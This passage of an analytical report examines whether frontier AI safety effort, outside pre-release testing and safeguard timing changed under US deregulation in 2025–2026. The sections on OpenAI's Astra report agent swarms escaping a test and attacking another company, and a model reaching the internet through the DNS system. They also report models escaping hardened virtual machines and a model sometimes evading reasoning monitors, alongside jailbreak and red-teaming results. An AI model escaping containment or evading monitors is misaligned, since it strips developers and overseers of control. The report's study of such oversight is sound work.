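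None of this measures the share of effort that developers put into safety. The 37 indicators include whether a company publishes safety research and whether it supports outside researchers, but not what fraction of its staff, money or compute it gives to safety. Davies's *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* reports that OpenAI responded to the winter grades by saying "we invest heavily in frontier safety research", but the statement did not include an amount.

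A good grade also depends on disclosure. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies report and sometimes has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. xAI skipped the survey in 2026 for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. The lower grade may reflect worse safety practices or only less disclosure. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

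The institute is also an advocate, and its views affect what it counts. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 petition, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that petition for honest reasons and still spend more on safety than its rivals.

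Changes to the index also make the trend harder to read. The 2026 edition has a new panel member and two new indicators, one on how companies respond to serious incidents and one on military uses of AI. A company could lose marks on those indicators without changing anything the earlier edition assessed. The 2026 reviewers also faulted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that voluntary safety was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The weakened pledges are better evidence of loosening than the letter grades, although a company can weaken a pledge about the future without moving any researchers off safety work now.

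### What counts as safety work

Even with full disclosure, the safety share would be hard to define, because much safety work also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, grew out of research on making AI do what people want, but it also made chatbots pleasant to use. The Future of Life Institute's survey lists it under "immediate product safety", apart from longer-term research such as studying how a model comes to deceive. A company could raise its reported safety share simply by classifying its whole feedback programme as safety work.

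Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to find a definition that companies cannot easily game. They want to limit the compute that goes into making models more capable, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. They admit that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect measure. They observe that the simplest robust rule would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then nobody could see what it spends on safety.

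The share of effort counted as safety depends heavily on how strictly safety work is defined. A project that makes a model both more honest and more useful is safety work under a generous definition but capabilities work under a strict one. If a company's safety share rose from 6% to 9% in the year after it adopted the generous definition, the rise would not show whether it had put a larger share of its effort into safety.

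Automation also makes the number of researchers a worse guide to how much research gets done. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. The estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic was rating its own AI, but even a much smaller increase would make headcounts less reliable.

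Safety work is also being automated, and a headcount would capture little of the automated work. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and hundreds of people have taken part. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method at least as good as all of them combined at defeating its filters against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it met the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' findings on its biological weapons filters. 凤凰网 reports that automated monitors also help oversee Anthropic's agents, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week and passing roughly 50 of them to people.

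Automation speeds up both safety and capability research, so a company cannot cite it as proof that safety is keeping pace. The important measure is how AI labour is split between them, and that labour runs on compute. As AI does more of the research, the way a company divides its compute becomes a better measure of its priorities, and the way it divides its staff becomes a worse one. Anthropic also calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

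### Auditing the compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check such figures. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who owns the job, which chips it uses, how long it runs, and what code or data it uses. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and use a mixture of AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities.

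About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an error estimate, and descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects that it had classed as non-capability work. An outside auditor would then verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to report the figures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial statements or another channel where false reporting carries real liability.

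In their made-up example of a disclosure, capability research takes 64% of compute, other research 4%, filters against misuse 4%, serving customers 21% and idle chips 7%. The other research is 4/68 of all research compute, or about 6%, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. Adding the misuse filters to both the safety compute and the total nearly doubles the share, to 8/72, or about 11%.

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme would survive determined cheating. A company could rent chips elsewhere and leave them out of the log, or mislabel capability research. With stronger auditing, they estimate, the error could stay at about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. That is accurate enough to police the change they have in mind, a fall in capability work from 66% of compute to 20%, but too coarse to show whether deregulation reduced safety's share. If the 6% refers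 to a company's total compute, the error could exceed the entire 4% that non-capability research receives in their example.

### What more safety compute might buy

A falling share matters only if safety research reduces the danger. Gan's model quantifies that effect for one developer, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The developer starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers.

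In the model, the catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the hazard is its monthly rate given that it has not happened yet. Having a powerful AI system in use adds risk every month, and each step to a stronger system adds more, however long the step takes. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that scales down both kinds of risk from then on, so early research protects more of the period than late research.

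The cumulative hazard H is the sum of the monthly hazards, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses the same model and gives the example of a 1% monthly hazard lasting a year, for which H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11%.

Gan considers a policy that takes extra safety compute from customers and spends more of it early. Customers lose about two months' worth of services. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, the policy cuts it to 51%, and if the chance is 25%, the policy cuts it to 14%. The hazard H falls by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second.

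The 75% and 25% are starting assumptions, and the near-halving depends on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, so none of these percentages is evidence of how dangerous AI is. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements, with a baseline taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo now leads.

The extra compute could come from capability research instead. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute, so halving that compute would slow research to about 71% of its former pace. Safety knowledge would have longer to build up before each new level of capability, but people would also live longer with the dangers of each level. Which source involves the smaller loss depends mainly on what happens after the race. If customers would then receive more than about 63.5% of the compute, they would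 lose a lot from delay, and taking the extra compute from them would involve the smaller loss. Below that level, capability research should give up some compute as well.

Gan also assumes that safety knowledge grows with safety's share of compute, not with the amount. The developer whose share fell from 10% to 5% while its safety compute grew fivefold would then be learning more slowly than before, but it would be learning faster if the amount mattered instead. Public data cannot establish which assumption is closer to the truth, so it is unclear whether a fall in the share means that a developer is learning more slowly about safety.

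Risk could change even if the share stayed steady. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan's earlier paper, treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and finds that under a rule fixing the division of compute, risk varies with that productivity. Two developers could both report a 6% share, and one could be far more dangerous because its safety research was not working.

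## Do outside testers see models before release?

Five leading American developers have agreed to let the US government examine their models before release, up from two in 2024. Private evaluators also now work inside some of these companies. Both facts count against the fear that deregulation would exclude outside testers, but most of the expansion in access came only after federal policy began to reverse in May 2026. The government's testing has also become more secretive and more focused on hacking.

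In pre-deployment testing, people outside the company examine a model before its release. They may find a danger that the developer missed or would prefer not to disclose. A developer's own account of its safety work is hard to check; figures on safety compute, for example, are scarce. If deregulation weakened outside testing, the decline should be measurable. Fewer developers might take part, or they might share fewer models, allow fewer days for testing, publish less, or release models without anyone having the power to delay them.

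Testers might also see less of each model. If they have only the interface that customers use, the safeguards will block many of the questions they need to ask. If the company gives them a version without safeguards, they can find out what the model would do for an attacker who bypassed them. To answer some questions, such as how much a model speeds up the company's own research, testers need internal records and interviews with staff. One kind of access can grow while another shrinks, so the number of testers alone is a poor measure of outside access.

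### From two agreements to five

The government's institute made its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Both companies promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

Both agreements remained in place after the change of administration, but officials renegotiated them to fit the Commerce Secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That announcement, dated 5 May 2026, also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It does not list the changes to the older agreements, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic now hand over more or less than they did in 2024.

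The announcement gives more detail about the depth of access. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies can join the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. This access is substantial, and a company that wanted only a government endorsement of its product would have little reason to offer it.

CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that companies had not released. The number of pre-release tests could be well below 40, because the agreements also cover assessments after release and NIST gives no breakdown. The running total would also have risen even if CAISI had tested half as many models in 2025 as in 2024, so outsiders can't use it to detect a decline. For that, they would need the number of frontier models that companies released each year and the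 share that CAISI tested before release.

Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies. The reporting duty in Biden's order, by contrast, did not depend on whether a company had volunteered.

Access to models is also of little use without experts to test them. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on emerging technology, said in June 2026 that there had been "no hiring of experts that you need to do this work", according to PYMNTS. He may not be a neutral judge, but there are other signs of strain. Axios reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, got the job after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly forced out within four days. The Congressional Research Service found that the June 2026 executive order relied on existing appropriations and left unclear what resources agencies would have for technical work such as building tests.

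### A secret threshold

That order, Executive Order 14409, created a second route for government testing, led by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, is only one of the bodies they consult.

The text in the Federal Register gave officials 60 days to build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify. A developer can ask for a ruling on a model it is still building. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive it.

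The order sets a maximum of thirty days but no minimum, so a company that offered the model for two days would be within its terms. But the period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be before the public launch, so the government could have a model for more than a month before ordinary customers do.

A threshold based on what a model can do is in one way better than Biden's, which used computing power as a rough proxy for danger. But Biden's threshold was public, while the new one is classified, so nobody outside the process can check whether it is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to all companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes bringing in federally funded research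 centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and do not depend on developers' money. It also recommends publishing criteria for trusted partners, since the order gives none.

The threshold covers only cyber ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below it. CAISI's own agreements partly fill that gap, because its mission includes biological and chemical weapons.

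The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August 2026 and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear two months later which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

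The uncertainty about foreign governments matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tests American models. *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), a letter from Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland to a parliamentary committee, describes work with the institute on the safety and security of the company's models as continuing in December. If the American framework gave US agencies access first, British testers could still see a model before release, but with less time. If it barred sharing altogether, they would have to wait until the release, and developers would lose a second opinion from a government with no stake in their success.

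### Who can delay a release?

On paper, nobody can require developers to get a license before releasing a model. The order rules this out, and Just Security argues that the administration could lawfully have required licenses only by relying on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or by getting a new one from Congress.

The government held up two of the most important releases of June 2026. It first imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and on Fable 5, the version of the same model meant for the public. PYMNTS says the controls blocked the release, while the Brennan Center (2026) describes a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable 5. Later that month, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a small number of organisations that the government had vetted (RANE, 2026). OpenAI complied but said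 it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default".

This doesn't fit neatly with either hypothesis. Biden's order gave officials no power to hold a model back, so in this respect the Trump administration was stricter than its predecessor, despite its commitment to deregulation. But it acted company by company, and Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* calls these actions "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Khan thought the measures were an overreaction and described the process as "almost vibes-based".

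Such a process may also make developers less open, and voluntary testing depends on their openness. If a developer expects a frightening result on a government test to lead to an export ban, and expects a rival that shares nothing to escape one, its safest course is to share less or share late. Clear rules would weaken that incentive because the company could work out the consequences of a bad result in advance. The Congressional Research Service raises a related concern, suggesting that Congress consider how such interventions affect companies' compliance.

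The White House accord of 29 September leaves open whether outside testers see models before release. Its signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the accord carries no penalties, and each company chooses its own evaluators and negotiates what they may see.

### How much time is enough?

The best public record of testing time comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. METR tested three successive versions of Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026.

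In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 through an API, the channel programmers use to send requests to a model, with a small amount of extra information from the company. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, so METR concluded that it would have to write more hard tasks before tests alone could establish a limit. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

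Anthropic gave outside testers more access to Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, including its visible reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI's contribution to the company's research. METR based its assessment mainly on this material and its knowledge of earlier trends, and used its own tests as a supplement.

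Once test tasks are too easy for a model, a tester with 38 of them learns little more in six months than in a week. As models improve, evaluators therefore rely more on what the company knows about its models, and so on the company's honesty. This also makes the depth of access more important than its length.

Another problem is that a developer can go on training a model after outside testers have finished. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) examined a snapshot that its later work calls "Model 3 Early". It recorded its observations on 23 September and published them 47 days later, on 9 November. Testing early does give a company time to act on what it learns. METR drafted the summaries for both Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and Anthropic could edit them before METR approved the final text.

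All these figures come from one tester and one developer, after federal policy had begun to reverse. They show what good access looked like in late 2026, but not whether companies cut testing time in 2025.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators could then check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

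Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that METR had begun to receive such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the six had company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators.

METR had already been working since August on a narrower question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for catastrophic risk because a company whose models improve faster has less time to notice and fix their flaws. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the project for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and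 the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not test the unreleased models for this project. It neither requested nor received access to them and worked from records and interviews, although its separate evaluation of Mythos 5.2 did cover one of the same models through an API. The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

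METR's central measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single number. Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on this index after October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

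METR estimated that progress was "around twice" the old rate for well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, the remaining 20% had other causes, so progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of those other causes. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

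The access let METR compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. Brinsa recounts that the public version described the acceleration as "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied 1.97. The public wording was not false, but "roughly two" would have informed readers better, and no outsider could have known that without seeing both versions.

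In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which matters for judging when the company should have tightened its safeguards.

### What the public could check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, and Bot Mutiny gives examples, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of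 bottlenecks.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. An outside check would have been far better evidence about safety effort than the company's own estimate of 6% for a single week in July.

The redactions, compared with METR's other work on Anthropic, suggest a trade-off between how much an evaluator sees and how much it can publish. Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) under the terms of the review, but it removed nothing.

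| METR's work, 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 evaluation | Ten business days with the model, 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Could edit the summary, subject to METR's approval |
| Misalignment review | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, and redacted nothing |
| Acceleration assessment | Eleven weeks of internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the key evidence |

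One innocent explanation for the pattern is that a reviewer who sees few secrets has little to redact. Anthropic said its redactions protected information that could speed up other AI developers. If it would, publishing that information could itself raise the risk.

That argument is weaker against a reader who would keep the evidence confidential. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the unredacted report. White refused on 4 December, but conceded that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December and pointed out that commercial sensitivity does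 not prevent private disclosure. Byrne's argument is stronger, because Anthropic had already trusted METR's staff with the material and a parliamentary committee is not a competitor. A committee could leak the report, but Anthropic did not make that argument in its letter.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

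In another example, from the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

METR's published criticism of Anthropic is some evidence that it isn't merely protecting its access. METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse. Anthropic gave METR deeper access afterwards.

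The objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor is backed by a regulator, while METR can only publish its findings, minus whatever the company redacts. Staffing is less of an obstacle than Gyges suggests. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is 27.5 person-weeks. Examining five developers to the same depth twice a year would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people working full time. Finding six people with the right skills may be difficult, but getting five companies to give them access is probably harder.

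OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but concluded that the arrangement fell short of the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz also thought it plausible that the same agreements satisfied the White House accord. If so, the accord requires less than the companies' leaders had offered two weeks before they signed it.

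Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that auditing is the right model at this stage. An auditor compares a company's claims with a standard, but there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, and companies do not make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that the evidence itself has to be public so that researchers can debate it and work out what the standards should be. Embedded evaluation as Anthropic practises it gives the public a trusted outsider's judgement with much of the evidence removed. Readers who trust METR can learn from this that progress has roughly doubled in speed, but other researchers can't use it to improve on METR's methods.

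### Wider access or narrower?

The evidence that access widened is strong for the whole period since January 2025 but weaker for the sixteen months of deregulation. CAISI kept testing throughout, and neither of the 2024 agreements lapsed. The clearest expansion within those months came from outside government. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models for the study, including the models' raw reasoning. No federal rule required this, so it is modest evidence that companies have their own reasons to submit to scrutiny.

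The three new agreements, the executive order, the accord and the embedded evaluators all came later, but there is little reason to credit deregulation for them. The private pledges of September followed several incidents with misbehaving models and signs that progress was speeding up, which would have pushed companies towards outside evaluators under almost any federal policy.

There is also a sound case that government access narrowed. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from safety, meaning making AI act on human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. Biden's order covered self-replication and biology as well as hacking, but the threshold in the 2026 order covers only hacking. The public never had a right to see test results, and it can no longer read the rule that determines which models are tested.

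The narrowing may do little damage to testing for attacks that people carry out with AI's help, because hacking and biological weapons are still on the government's list and testers in classified facilities can use methods that would be dangerous to publish. But CAISI's stated mission does not include loss of human control, and the order's threshold does not measure it. Much of the outside testing for that danger therefore now falls to METR and a few other private groups, which see only what companies choose to show them.

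## How long after a model crosses a danger threshold do safeguards arrive?

Anthropic and OpenAI have usually had stronger safeguards running when they released a model that might have crossed a capability threshold. Safeguards inside the companies have come later. In 2026 OpenAI took between one day and eight weeks, depending on the safeguard, to secure its own research systems after finding that an unreleased model might be critically dangerous. All the dated cases come from 2025 or later, so they can't show whether deregulation lengthened the delay.

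### Measuring the lag

The safeguard lag is the number of days from when a model crosses a danger threshold to when the safeguards meant for that threshold start working. It is negative if the safeguards were working first. Suppose that on 1 April a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and filters that reliably block such help start working on 1 June. The lag is 61 days. If the filters had been working since 1 March, the lag would be −31 days.

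A developer tests its models at intervals, so it knows only that a model crossed the threshold after the last test below it, on date a, and no later than the first test above it, on date b. If safeguards start working on date s, the lag between crossing and safeguards is at least s − b and less than s − a. With tests on 1 March and 1 June and working safeguards on 15 June, the lag is at least 14 days and less than 106. Developers normally announce b, which gives the shortest lag in the range, so a company that tests rarely looks quicker than it is. If a company never tests, there is no crossing date from which to measure the lag.

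Even the date when a model crosses a threshold is a matter of judgement. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. Companies have responded by applying safeguards once they can no longer rule out a crossing. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached a threshold and one that its developer treats as if it had. The difference hardly matters for safety, but it makes the delay harder to measure, because a company that acts as a precaution may never establish when the crossing happened.

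The date when safeguards arrive is no more certain than the date when a model crosses the threshold. A company can announce a filter that attackers get past the next day. It may also apply safeguards to customers' use of a model but not to its own, even though its staff and automated systems use the model first. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to safeguards before release for a model rated "High", and during development as well for one rated "Critical", the top level. The same model can therefore have no lag for the public but a lag of several weeks inside the company.

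### Five cases

| Model | Threshold | When it crossed | When safeguards arrived | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, May 2025) | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Between February and May 2025, if at all | By release | Zero or negative at release; at most about three months internally |
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI, July 2025) | "High" in biology | Uncertain; an April model may have crossed first | By release | Zero or negative, or about three months if the April model crossed |
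| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | No dated finding | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot be calculated |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | No dated finding | Unknown | Restricted from the start | None for the general public; internal lag unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, August to October 2026) | "Critical" in hacking | By 6 August 2026 | 7 August to 1 October | Zero at release; 1 to 56 days or more internally |

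Claude Opus 4 is the best evidence that a developer can put safeguards in place early. Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be safely below a threshold for helping people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But the model had improved on related tasks, so Anthropic decided to give its next top model stronger protection whether or not tests showed a need. It paid outsiders to attack the new filters while they were running on the older model, then switched them on for Opus 4. If Opus 4 crossed the threshold, it did so in the roughly three months between the two releases, so the internal lag was no longer than that. Otherwise, the safeguards arrived before the threshold was crossed.

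The protections covered less than the threshold did. The real-time conversation filters covered only biological weapons at first, and Anthropic designed its security measures to stop thieves not working for a state. Outside testers also found a few jailbreaks that might have worked. Anthropic fixed those and said it aimed to strengthen its filters within days to weeks of any new discovery, so each new jailbreak starts another short lag. According to *Activating ASL3 protections*, Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold, so even a safeguard that arrives early may be temporary.

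OpenAI took a similar step two months later. Its *ChatGPT agent system card* classed the product, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user, as High capability in biology and chemistry. The company activated the safeguards even though it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By the company's account, the safeguards arrived before the agent crossed the danger threshold or at the same time.

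The safeguards may instead have arrived about three months late. *ChatGPT Agent*, a post by ailabwatch, found that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had released in April. If the agent was over the threshold, o3 may have been too. By April o3 had also matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. But language models did not help novices in the later laboratory trial, which gives some reason to doubt that either model had crossed the threshold. The post also complained that OpenAI had not said whether it claimed to have the security controls that a High rating requires, and that outsiders could hardly disprove such a claim.

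xAI's Grok 4, which came out the same month as ChatGPT agent, has to stay blank. Without a dated finding that the model had crossed a threshold and a dated test of its safeguards, there is no bound on either side. The blank should not be read as a zero. If companies that test and disclose are the only ones with measurable lags, the average will look better than the industry does.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it confirmed that it was keeping the model private because of the risk of exploitation, according to Foxxelabs' *OpenAI's Cybersecurity-Focused GPT-5.4-Cyber Model Marks Strategic Shift in Capability-Gating* (2026). This restriction works from the first day and needs no filter, so the public never had the model without protection. But it doesn't cover the period before April when the model existed inside Anthropic, and it helps only until another developer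 or an open-weight model offers the same ability.

### OpenAI's eight weeks

The most complete record is for Astra, and OpenAI wrote most of it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September.

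Astra may have crossed the threshold before 6 August. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical' hacking capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced the previous Sunday that Astra had solved ten long-standing mathematical problems. Mathematics is not hacking, but a very capable version of the model was evidently at work at least four days before the finding. The days in this table are therefore minimums:

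| Safeguard | Date | Days after 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| First extra controls and monitoring of Astra | 7 August | 1 |
| Largest training run restarts under new security rules | 28 August | 22 |
| Protections for public release | 3 September | 28 |
| Training resumes after OpenAI repairs its containment | 1 October | 56 |

Only some of the 56 days were dangerous, because OpenAI stopped any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules, and a model can't attack anything while it isn't running. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks from late July, before it stopped any training because of a threshold, after a swarm of its agents escaped from a test and attacked another company.

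OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had focused its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the July breach. If so, the company already had adequate safeguards but was not applying them to its own research. Its framework did not require it to, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

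The new controls also had a gap. On 20 September an unreleased model that was meant to have no internet access found it could reach a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models again and admitted the gap in its network restrictions. If the gap had existed since the large run restarted on 28 August, OpenAI had trained for 23 days with faulty restrictions. The second pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI then described its new containment in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, and reported that its strongest models, which it had set to attack the defences, had escaped from hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet.

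Responses also became faster. In August OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and gave staff another 30 to check whether it was a false alarm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that by November its monitors would automatically halt a job if they detected contact with the internet, and research systems would stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order. The 30-minute and 35-second figures measure different things, since the 35 seconds start only when a person or system gives the order.

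Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations first, with paying customers to follow within days, and limited its strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. If the safeguards worked, there was no lag between public access and protection. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who could make twenty independent attempts would have about an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83). The real chance should be much lower, because the products have further filters and OpenAI chose the prompts to be difficult.

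How long safeguards withstand a persistent expert would be a better measure than the date a company switches them on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a step toward this with a test in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a given number of attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, but OpenAI also found that it was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning reveals. When testers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Reading that reasoning was one of the main protections OpenAI had added in August, so a safeguard that arrived on time can lose some of its value with the next model.

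### When a company moves the threshold

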